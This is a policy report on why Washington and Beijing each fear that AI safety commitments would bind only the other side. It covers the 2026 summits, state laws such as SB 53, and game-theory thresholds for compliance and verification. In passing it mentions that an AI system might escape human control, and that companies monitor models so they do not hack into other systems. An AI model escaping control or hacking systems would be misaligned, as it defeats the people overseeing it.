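# Why the United States and China each fear that AI safety commitments would bind only one side

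## The commitments, the two governments and their AI talks

The United States and China make the world's most capable AI systems, and the leaders of both countries say the technology carries serious risks. Their governments first held official talks on AI in 2024. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a communication line between the two governments for AI emergencies. They did not agree to slow AI development or to refrain from building any type of system.

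At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. After agreeing at the summit to discuss the dangers of AI with China, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He put the lead at a year to a year and a half and said he did not want to open American work up to a rival.

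Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up, Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Three days after the state visit ended, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the Americans but wanted the United Nations as the main channel, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

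### Terms

A safety commitment is a promise by a company or a state to test AI, limit it, report on it or keep human control over it. Many are voluntary, so the company or state that made them can drop them without breaking a law. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. A company that ignored this promise would be criticized in the press but would not be fined.

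A binding commitment is a legal duty. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that do not. Binding commitments differ less from nonbinding ones when they are made by countries, because no court can reliably punish a great power. A treaty still creates a legal duty, which a joint statement usually does not, and the United States and China have no treaty on AI.

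Compliance means doing what a commitment requires, whether or not anyone is watching. A laboratory that has promised to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons complies only if it also tests the models it keeps for its own staff. Verification means checking, by inspection, records or technical means, that the other side complies. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Washington and Beijing have agreed on nothing similar for AI. A country can comply without verification, but its rival then has only its word for it, and most of the argument between the two governments stems from this problem.

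Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Lim and Kok, writing in September 2026, gave Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the American and Chinese examples, and described China as slightly behind. Because the frontier changes as AI improves, a rule that names today's frontier models will soon cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Nvidia's H200 processor, for example, can train a customer-service chatbot or a model that picks targets out of drone footage. The United States therefore restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China through export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI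 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, has *anquan* in its Chinese title, so "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally faithful translation. The document covers the accidents and loss of control that an English reader may expect "safety" to mean, but also data leaks and threats to social stability.

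The two governments now use different official names for the technology. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

### Official contacts, 2024 to 2026

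- 14 May 2024, Geneva: Diplomats and security officials held the first government talks on AI, behind closed doors, six months after Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to start them. They issued no joint statement.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13 to 15 May 2026, Beijing: On the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, Trump discussed an official AI dialogue with Xi. They did not formalise it.
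- 23 to 25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi established the dialogue, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and Xi asked for closer coordination against AI risks. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

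National security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, but the 2026 dialogue in Washington is led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said that the two men had set up the dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and had held a first session during consultations on 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both negotiators have direct access to their presidents. The arrangement also puts the dangers of AI on the same agenda as tariffs and chips, so either side can suspect the other of using one issue to bargain over another.

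The two governments described the September result in nearly the same words. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes the same dialogue and channel. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither government explained which incidents would count or what one would have to tell the other. On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

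The record of Shenzhen is less clear. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would be the most far-reaching understanding of the series, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks contains it. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin did sign a declaration. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), its four points cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and none mentions AI.

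That week, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of SI. But he also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Fox News reported that he said both leaders wanted regulations. Perhaps he accepts limits that two presidents agree on but rejects any that an international body would write. If so, his position is nearly the opposite of China's, which is that the United Nations should come first.

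### Who is bound by what

The table lists the main instruments that concern the two countries. For voluntary ones, the fifth column shows who made the promise or who the guidance is for.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Binding? | Whom it covers | Does it limit the military? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | July 2023 | Yes | Firms that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | No |
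| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea | May 2024 | No | Signatory companies | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Chinese standards committee TC260 | September 2024, revised September 2025 | No | AI developers, providers and users in China | No |
| Biden-Xi statement | The two presidents | November 2024 | No | Both governments | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
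| SB 53 | State of California | September 2025 | Yes | Developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties on the largest | No |
| SI/AI dialogue and incident channel | The two governments, in separate releases | September 2026 | No | Both governments | Not stated |
| Shenzhen understanding | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | November 2026 | No, and unwritten | Both governments | Major military operations |

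Both binding instruments apply to companies, and neither covers the armed forces. The Chinese measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, which leaves out most military and much state research. The table's entries on the armed forces are presidential understandings that give neither side a way to check on the other. The European Union's AI Act, which binds American and Chinese firms that sell in Europe, also excludes systems built solely for military use.

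The table therefore gives some support to each side's worry about the other. Chinese law regulates chatbots but leaves the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, alone. American law also leaves the Pentagon alone, and the main American statute on the list comes from a single state.

### The two fears

Many people in Washington and Beijing fear that their own side would keep a commitment while the other evaded it.

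The American fear starts from how visible American AI is. The leading US companies publish reports on their models, their employees talk to journalists, Congress can summon their executives, and courts can enforce a rule against them. If Washington accepted a binding limit on frontier AI, many people could notice a breach and some would have reason to expose it. In China the Communist Party supervises the courts and the press, and a state laboratory or military institute could continue a forbidden project without outsiders learning of it. The limit would then slow only the United States. Those who hold this view think far more is at stake than lost sales. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in a September 2026 essay, but he also wrote there that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". They also point to recent conduct. On 8 September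 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless, Lim and Kok reported, but Americans who believe the charge see little reason to expect the same firms to honour a safety pledge.

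China worries more about the terms of a commitment than about secret cheating. Because China is behind, a promise to freeze frontier AI at its current level would keep the United States ahead even if every American laboratory complied. Chinese officials and scholars see the export controls as containment, their word for a US policy of blocking China's technological rise, and they view US safety proposals with the same suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department added to that suspicion by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent's Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had helped to write the rule, as Bloomberg reported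 in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. American leaders also say openly that they mean to stay ahead. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards this "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the AI competition. China would rather have the rules written where the United States is one voice among many. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology's development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports the remark alongside Trump's rejection of global regulation.

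## How the fear of being the only one to comply works

During the Cold War, scholars began to study states' fear of being the only one to keep a promise about nuclear weapons. They explained why states that don't want conflict still fear each other, and they used simple game-theory models to work out how sure a government must be that its rival will comply before it complies itself. Applied to AI, the same reasoning suggests that the American and Chinese fears have different causes and need different remedies.

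### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the lack of any authority that can enforce promises between states. For example, before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade, so Germans had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

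Even a step meant to reassure can alarm the other side. In the 2010s, Americans and Chinese took part in a closed-door crisis simulation funded by the US military. In the scenario, China and the Philippines were in a dispute at sea, and the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to show restraint. The Chinese team decided that the carrier was now harder to hit and in an ideal place to attack from. One of the organisers told the story in 2026 in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. A single anecdote can't show how often such misreadings happen. In this case, the teams agreed on where the ship had gone and disagreed only about why, so better monitoring would not have settled the disagreement.

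The harm a misreading does depends partly on who knows about it. In the models in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), the two sides eventually cooperate if a misperception is public but stay trapped in conflict if it is private. If the Americans in the simulation had never learned how the Chinese read the carrier's move, they would probably have seen the Chinese reaction as unprovoked hostility.

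AI safety work can cause the same trouble. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a laboratory has to let the model try on a simulated grid. The laboratory would call this a safety test, but an intelligence officer in the other country could reasonably see it as a weapons trial.

### Two games

Game theorists describe the choice between keeping and breaking a promise with two standard games. In both, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

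In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each player likes mutual cooperation best. The second name comes from Rousseau's story, in which hunters who stay together trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. No hunter wants to betray the group, but one who doubts that the others will stay will leave first to chase the rabbit. Jervis pointed out that voicing this doubt makes things worse, because the others then expect the doubter to defect and have more reason to defect themselves.

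One government may want mutual restraint most of all while the other would prefer to cheat, and neither can see the other's preferences.

Jervis found an early example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, its author wrote, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He therefore recommended building. Jervis noticed that he never considered the case in which neither country built a railway. The argument that America must race because China will race often leaves out mutual restraint in the same way. Its defenders could fairly reply that mutual restraint is an option only if it is attainable, but they would have to show that it isn't.

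Repeating the prisoner's dilemma encourages cooperation, since a player who cheats today can expect the other to cheat tomorrow. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, added that players must be able to tell cooperation from defection. That is hard when the forbidden act is a computation inside a data centre. Repetition also stops deterring cheating if one side believes that a decisive lead in AI would end the contest, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate.

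### How much confidence a side needs

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit frontier AI, and each can keep the deal or race in secret. Each side then faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists label with the letters below. The numbers are invented for illustration and represent only how much a side likes each outcome compared with the others.

| Outcome for one side | Letter | Toy value |
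|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | R | 4 |
| It cheats while the other keeps | T | 3 |
| Both race | P | 2 |
| It keeps while the other cheats | S | 0 |

Since R is higher than T, this is an assurance game. Let q be one side's confidence that the other will keep the deal. By keeping the deal itself it can expect qR + (1 − q)S, and by cheating it can expect qT + (1 − q)P. Keeping is at least as good as cheating when

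q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what a side loses by being the only one to comply, and R − T is what it loses by cheating a partner that complies. With the toy values, complying makes sense only if q, the probability that the other side complies, is at least 2/3 (67%). A government that put the odds of Chinese compliance at 60% would therefore race, even though it preferred mutual compliance to any other outcome and thought China more likely to comply than not.

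The result depends heavily on S, the payoff for complying alone. If S is −6 instead of 0, the confidence a country needs that the other will comply rises from 67% to 89%. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. His example was the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters believed that such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Anyone who thinks, as Amodei does, that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous is in the same position as the supporters of the crash programme.

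A large lead should make a state less afraid of being the only one to comply. Jervis argued that states able to withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. If Trump is right that America is a year or more ahead, it could be cheated for some months and still recover, so it should need less confidence in China's compliance than American critics of safety commitments suppose. Jervis also saw a drawback. A state that is safe because it is stronger than the others can use that strength to exploit them, and they know it.

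### When each side can see the other's cheating

Verification changes the sums. Suppose a side that discovers a cheat in time goes back to racing, so that both get P. If this happens with probability d, the payoffs for cheating and for being cheated become averages:

T′ = (1 − d)T + dP and S′ = (1 − d)S + dP.

When the chance of detection (d) is 50%, the expected payoff is 2.5 for the cheater (T′) and 1 for the victim (S′), and each side needs only 40% confidence that the other will comply. At 90% detection, it needs about 10%. Detection lowers this threshold by reducing both the reward for cheating and the harm to the victim. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) likewise counts two effects, on the chance of catching an evader and on how much the evader gains.

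The example so far assumes that both sides are equally easy to watch, but Americans fear that China is harder. Suppose China would catch American cheating 90% of the time, because American companies leak and courts can question them, while the United States would catch Chinese cheating only 20% of the time. For the Americans, S′ is then 0.4 and T′ is 2.1, so they need to be 46% confident that China will comply. For the Chinese, S′ is 1.8 and T′ is 2.8, so they need to be only 14% confident that the United States will.

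China can thus accept the deal on much weaker evidence than the United States can, so the American complaint is reasonable on these assumptions. But America's openness also helps the United States. If both countries were as hard to watch as China, each would need 57%. Openness lowers China's figure to 14%. It also lowers America's own figure to 46%, because American officials who expect exposure have less to gain by cheating.

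### When the terms favour one side

The Chinese fear concerns R, the payoff when both sides comply. If the deal freezes AI at its present level, it preserves the American lead. China would still prefer both sides keeping the deal to both sides racing, but not by much. Suppose, then, that China's R falls from 4 to 2.5 and everything else stays the same.

China would now get a payoff of 2.5 if both countries complied and 2.8 if it cheated while the United States complied. It would therefore do better to cheat even if it were certain that the United States would comply. Its payoffs have changed from those of an assurance game to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

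| Toy case | China catches US cheating | US catches Chinese cheating | Confidence the US needs | Confidence China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 0% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Even, moderate | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Even, strong | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Even, weak | 20% | 20% | 57% | 57% |
| Uneven | 90% | 20% | 46% | 14% |
| Uneven, and the freeze preserves a US lead | 90% | 20% | 46% | None is enough |

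In the last row the American threshold is still 46%, but the Americans can work out that China's dislike of the terms gives it a reason to cheat. They would expect it to cheat, so they would race. Both countries would then get 2, although both would have been better off keeping the deal.

Better verification could make this deal work. If the United States caught more than half of Chinese cheating, China's T′ would fall below 2.5, and at 90% China would need 33% confidence that the United States would comply. But if the freeze cut China's R below 2, the value of an open race, no inspection would help, because China would do better by refusing to sign. Inspectors could in principle ease the American fear, which is mostly about information, but easing the Chinese fear would require changing the terms, because it concerns what the deal is worth even if both sides comply.

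### After detection

The calculations above assume that a side which catches the other cheating will react, and that its reaction will restore the balance. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought people assumed this far too readily. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a memorandum for the research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. In January 1961 he made the case to a wider audience in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?"

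Fred Iklé wrote in 1961 that a country planning a violation will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb ..." (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and he thought the injured country might let a violation pass to protect other policies it cared about more. That could easily happen with AI, since the officials who would have to respond to a breach are also negotiating over tariffs.

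Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a treaty violation. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the treaty, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that. Restoring the balance alone is a weak deterrent, because a cheat gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught.

The toy example has this defect, because a cheat who is caught still gets P. Suppose instead that China got 0 if it was caught cheating, and that the punisher lost nothing by punishing a cheat. Even under the unfavourable freeze, and with a 20% chance of being caught, China's payoff for cheating would drop to 2.4, just below its 2.5 for complying. It would then keep the deal if it were at least 67% sure that the Americans would comply.

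Iklé said that a country that wants to deter violations must show it is ready to make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and risking a fiercer arms race. The United States also has less left to threaten China with because it already restricts sales of advanced chips there.

The reaction also has to come in time. A laboratory that trains a forbidden model in secret still has the model after someone finds out. If the discovery comes late, the honest side returns to the race from behind and gets less than P.

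It must also be clear that a violation took place. Iklé was writing mainly about a ban on nuclear tests, and a country either tests a bomb or doesn't. Roberts noted that compliance with later treaties was harder to judge, especially on biological weapons, where states may do defensive but not offensive research and the line between them is unclear. He added that many American allies had come to doubt Washington's evidence of violations. A government accused of training a model to break into computer networks could say it was looking for weaknesses in its own networks.

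### Whether mistrust can be reduced

A government's confidence in its rival can change. Scholars known as offensive realists say it can never rise high enough, because no state can be sure of another's intentions and a prudent one must assume the worst. The political scientist Andrew Kydd disagreed. He defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the notation used here, a state is trustworthy if its R is higher than its T, and mistrust is doubt about which game the other side is playing.

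Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when trustworthy states could recognise each other. They need a costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state would risk and an untrustworthy one would not. He showed that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, and he used this argument to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's conduct at the end of the Cold War.

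Kydd's model has two rounds, the first usually for smaller stakes. If the first stakes are tiny, an untrustworthy state also cooperates, to set up a bigger betrayal later. If they are very high, even a trustworthy state is too afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes, only trustworthy states take the risk, so cooperating shows that a state is trustworthy. Kydd held that this middle range always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start, but that with less trust they have to begin with smaller stakes.

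Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money. A computer paired them at random and gave each either trustworthy or untrustworthy payoffs. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. In the second round, a trustworthy player got $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for being exploited. Under the formula, these payoffs give a threshold of 50%, so players who started with a chance of one in three needed some reassurance before cooperating made sense.

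The results partly supported Kydd's argument. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first had been intermediate. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85% when they were highest. But these signals reassured players less than Kydd's reasoning implied. When initial trust was low, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, so the results may not apply to governments. But governments have much more to lose and less clear signals to read, so it is hard to see why they would do better.

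Mistrust can also be correct. Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2007, first published 2005) that most Western mistrust of the Soviet Union during the Cold War was justified, because the Soviets were not trustworthy.

By Kydd's standard, the new AI dialogue and incident channel are weak evidence of good faith, because they require so little that a government planning to cheat would have joined them too. Signals that require more would not settle the Chinese fear either. Under the freeze in the toy example, China would cheat because of what the deal offers it, even if the Americans proved their honesty beyond doubt.

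### What the model leaves out

Each country in the model is a single player. In reality, a government can intend to comply while one of its companies does not, so the rival has to be confident that all of them will comply. If ten companies each independently have a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%, below the 67% threshold in the simplest case.

Domestic politics can also undo a deal that both leaders want. Jervis observed that decision makers cannot bind their successors, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Jervis also thought that states find it harder to cooperate when an arms industry presses for more weapons. An AI company with investors to satisfy could apply similar pressure. The model also assumes that inspection has no drawbacks, although inspectors may see commercial and military secrets unrelated to the deal.

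Accidents matter more than any of this. The toy values assume that the only danger to each side is the other's gain. If a race might also produce a system that nobody can control, both countries could suffer, whichever of them built it. Suppose both governments believe this and subtract one point from every outcome in which anyone races or cheats. In the simplest case, the threshold drops from 67% to 50%. Under the freeze that favours America, China's payoff for cheating falls from 2.8 to 1.8, well below the 2.5 it gets for complying, and 22% confidence becomes enough for it to comply.

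The risk of a disaster makes a freeze attractive to both governments only if both take that risk seriously. If Washington does but Beijing thinks the risk is exaggerated, China will still see the freeze as a bad bargain. Conversely, an American president who is sure of winning the race and sees little danger in it may prefer an open race to any deal, and would then turn down even a treaty that he could verify perfectly.

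## The American case that binding rules would hold back only American firms

Trump talked much like that president in September 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart (High IQ!) President", as The National reported in *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026). The post, which Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quoted at length, also said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

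Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar case. When CNN's Jake Tapper asked him on 13 September about regulating AI, he warned that "China will overlap us", according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two weeks later he said that if Congress regulated too heavily "we'll lose the race to China", and that technology companies should largely police themselves. He also called opposition to new data centres "a Chinese psyop". In August the social network X had said that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* Only about 200 of them had posted material that could sway the American debate on AI and energy, which is weak evidence for a campaign big enough to explain the opposition.

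The public seems less worried about the race than Johnson is. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, cited in the same article, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies were doing too little to prevent a catastrophe, and 55% supported slowing AI development. Respondents put safe development well ahead of global competitiveness. Still, a voter could support a slowdown in general but oppose one that China ignored.

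By November Trump's language had changed. Back from Shenzhen, he told reporters that SI "may be too super" and that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). News agencies differed on what he had rejected in his APEC speech the day before. AFP quoted him as saying "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026), and Bloomberg quoted "robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). If Bloomberg heard him correctly, the joint guardrails would have to be weak to be consistent with the speech.

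### The argument in steps

Trump and Johnson were mostly talking about the United States regulating alone. The case against a shared commitment needs more steps, because it has to hold even if China signs the same rule. People who make it reason roughly as follows:

1. A rule restrains people only if someone can discover a breach and punish it.
2. In the United States, employees, journalists, Congress and the courts can do this.
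3. In China, nobody independent of the Communist Party can force the state to keep a promise it wants to break.
4. The state would sometimes want to break this one, because a lead in AI would bring military and economic power.
5. A rule that both countries adopted would therefore slow American laboratories all the time, and Chinese laboratories only when that suited Beijing.

The American argument is persuasive about the Chinese state but much less so about private Chinese companies. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power, and Alibaba publicly accepted the decision. If Beijing decided that a limit on AI served its interests, it could probably impose it on private companies faster than Washington could. So the American worry is that either a state laboratory would break the rule on orders or officials would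 ignore a company's violation because they like what it is building.

Independent courts can both strengthen and weaken an American promise, because they can punish a company for breaking a rule but can also strike the rule down. New York's legislators limited their AI law to models that companies develop or operate in the state, which may help it survive legal challenges, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Trump has also urged Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In a post that Quartz reported, he said that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how long any American rule would last.

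### What American rules require

The main American statute is SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

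A large company must publish and follow a safety plan, and it must report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that threatens someone's life, to the state within 15 days, or in some cases within 24 hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. It may not silence covered employees who have good reason to think it is endangering the public or breaking the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

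New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Legislators first defined a large developer by the computing power it used, but switched to revenue, as California had, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The threshold is $500 million, as in California, and includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original, and a company that fails to file its disclosures pays $1,000 a day, according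 to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. MultiState noted that the final text dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

The New York law, as worded, could cover a Chinese company. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so the law's heavier duties could apply if its models run in the state. New York could demand Alibaba's safety plan and might be able to collect a fine from its American business, but it would have a much harder time finding out what Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou had tested. American critics expect the same difficulty with a treaty.

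Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, includes the outside check that New York had dropped. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* described it at the time as the first state law with that requirement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency legislation. These laws make companies disclose how they address the dangers of their models, but a company that discloses everything can still build more powerful ones.

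The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities while training and running them, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of reports. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the companies do not have to use the same tests.

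On 3 December the White House published dates for some of these commitments. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by then too. Missing these deadlines would embarrass a company but would not be illegal.

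These rules cost a leading company little. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that California or New York counts as large. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Rules this light could hardly let China "overlap" anyone, so the American case has to be about stronger rules that do not exist yet.

Amodei proposed binding rules in the same essay. An outside body would have to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Such tests would delay releases and American companies would lose sales, but a company waiting for approval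 could still use the model in its own research unless the rule forbade that too. A limit on training would set a company back much further, because it would never have the model. The prediction that rules would give China the lead is therefore much stronger against a limit on training than against a testing requirement, and Johnson did not distinguish between them in those remarks.

### What Chinese rules require

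The claim that China has no comparable restrictions is wrong if it means that Chinese AI companies can do as they like. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the country's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies must register their models and have them tested to technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. Regulators first wanted to control what AI put online, and have since added labelling, strict rules for companion chatbots and some early safeguards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

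The 2023 Interim Measures, which cover only companies that offer generative AI to the public, are the centre of this system. They also regulate how models are trained, Poe Zhao, an analyst and founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express. Companies must handle training data properly and follow rules for annotating (labelling) it, and regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before launch. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some hidden in the file.

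California has nothing like that security assessment, but its law covers some conduct that China's rules leave alone.

| What a large company does | California's SB 53 | China's binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a powerful model only among its own staff | It must send the state confidential summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Do not apply |
| Opens a chatbot to the public | It must publish a report on the model, but needs no approval | It must pass an assessment and file first, if the service could sway opinion |
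| Posts a model online for anyone to download | It must publish the same report | May not apply |
| Runs a chatbot that writes subversive text | No duty | It must remove the text, correct the model and tell the regulator |

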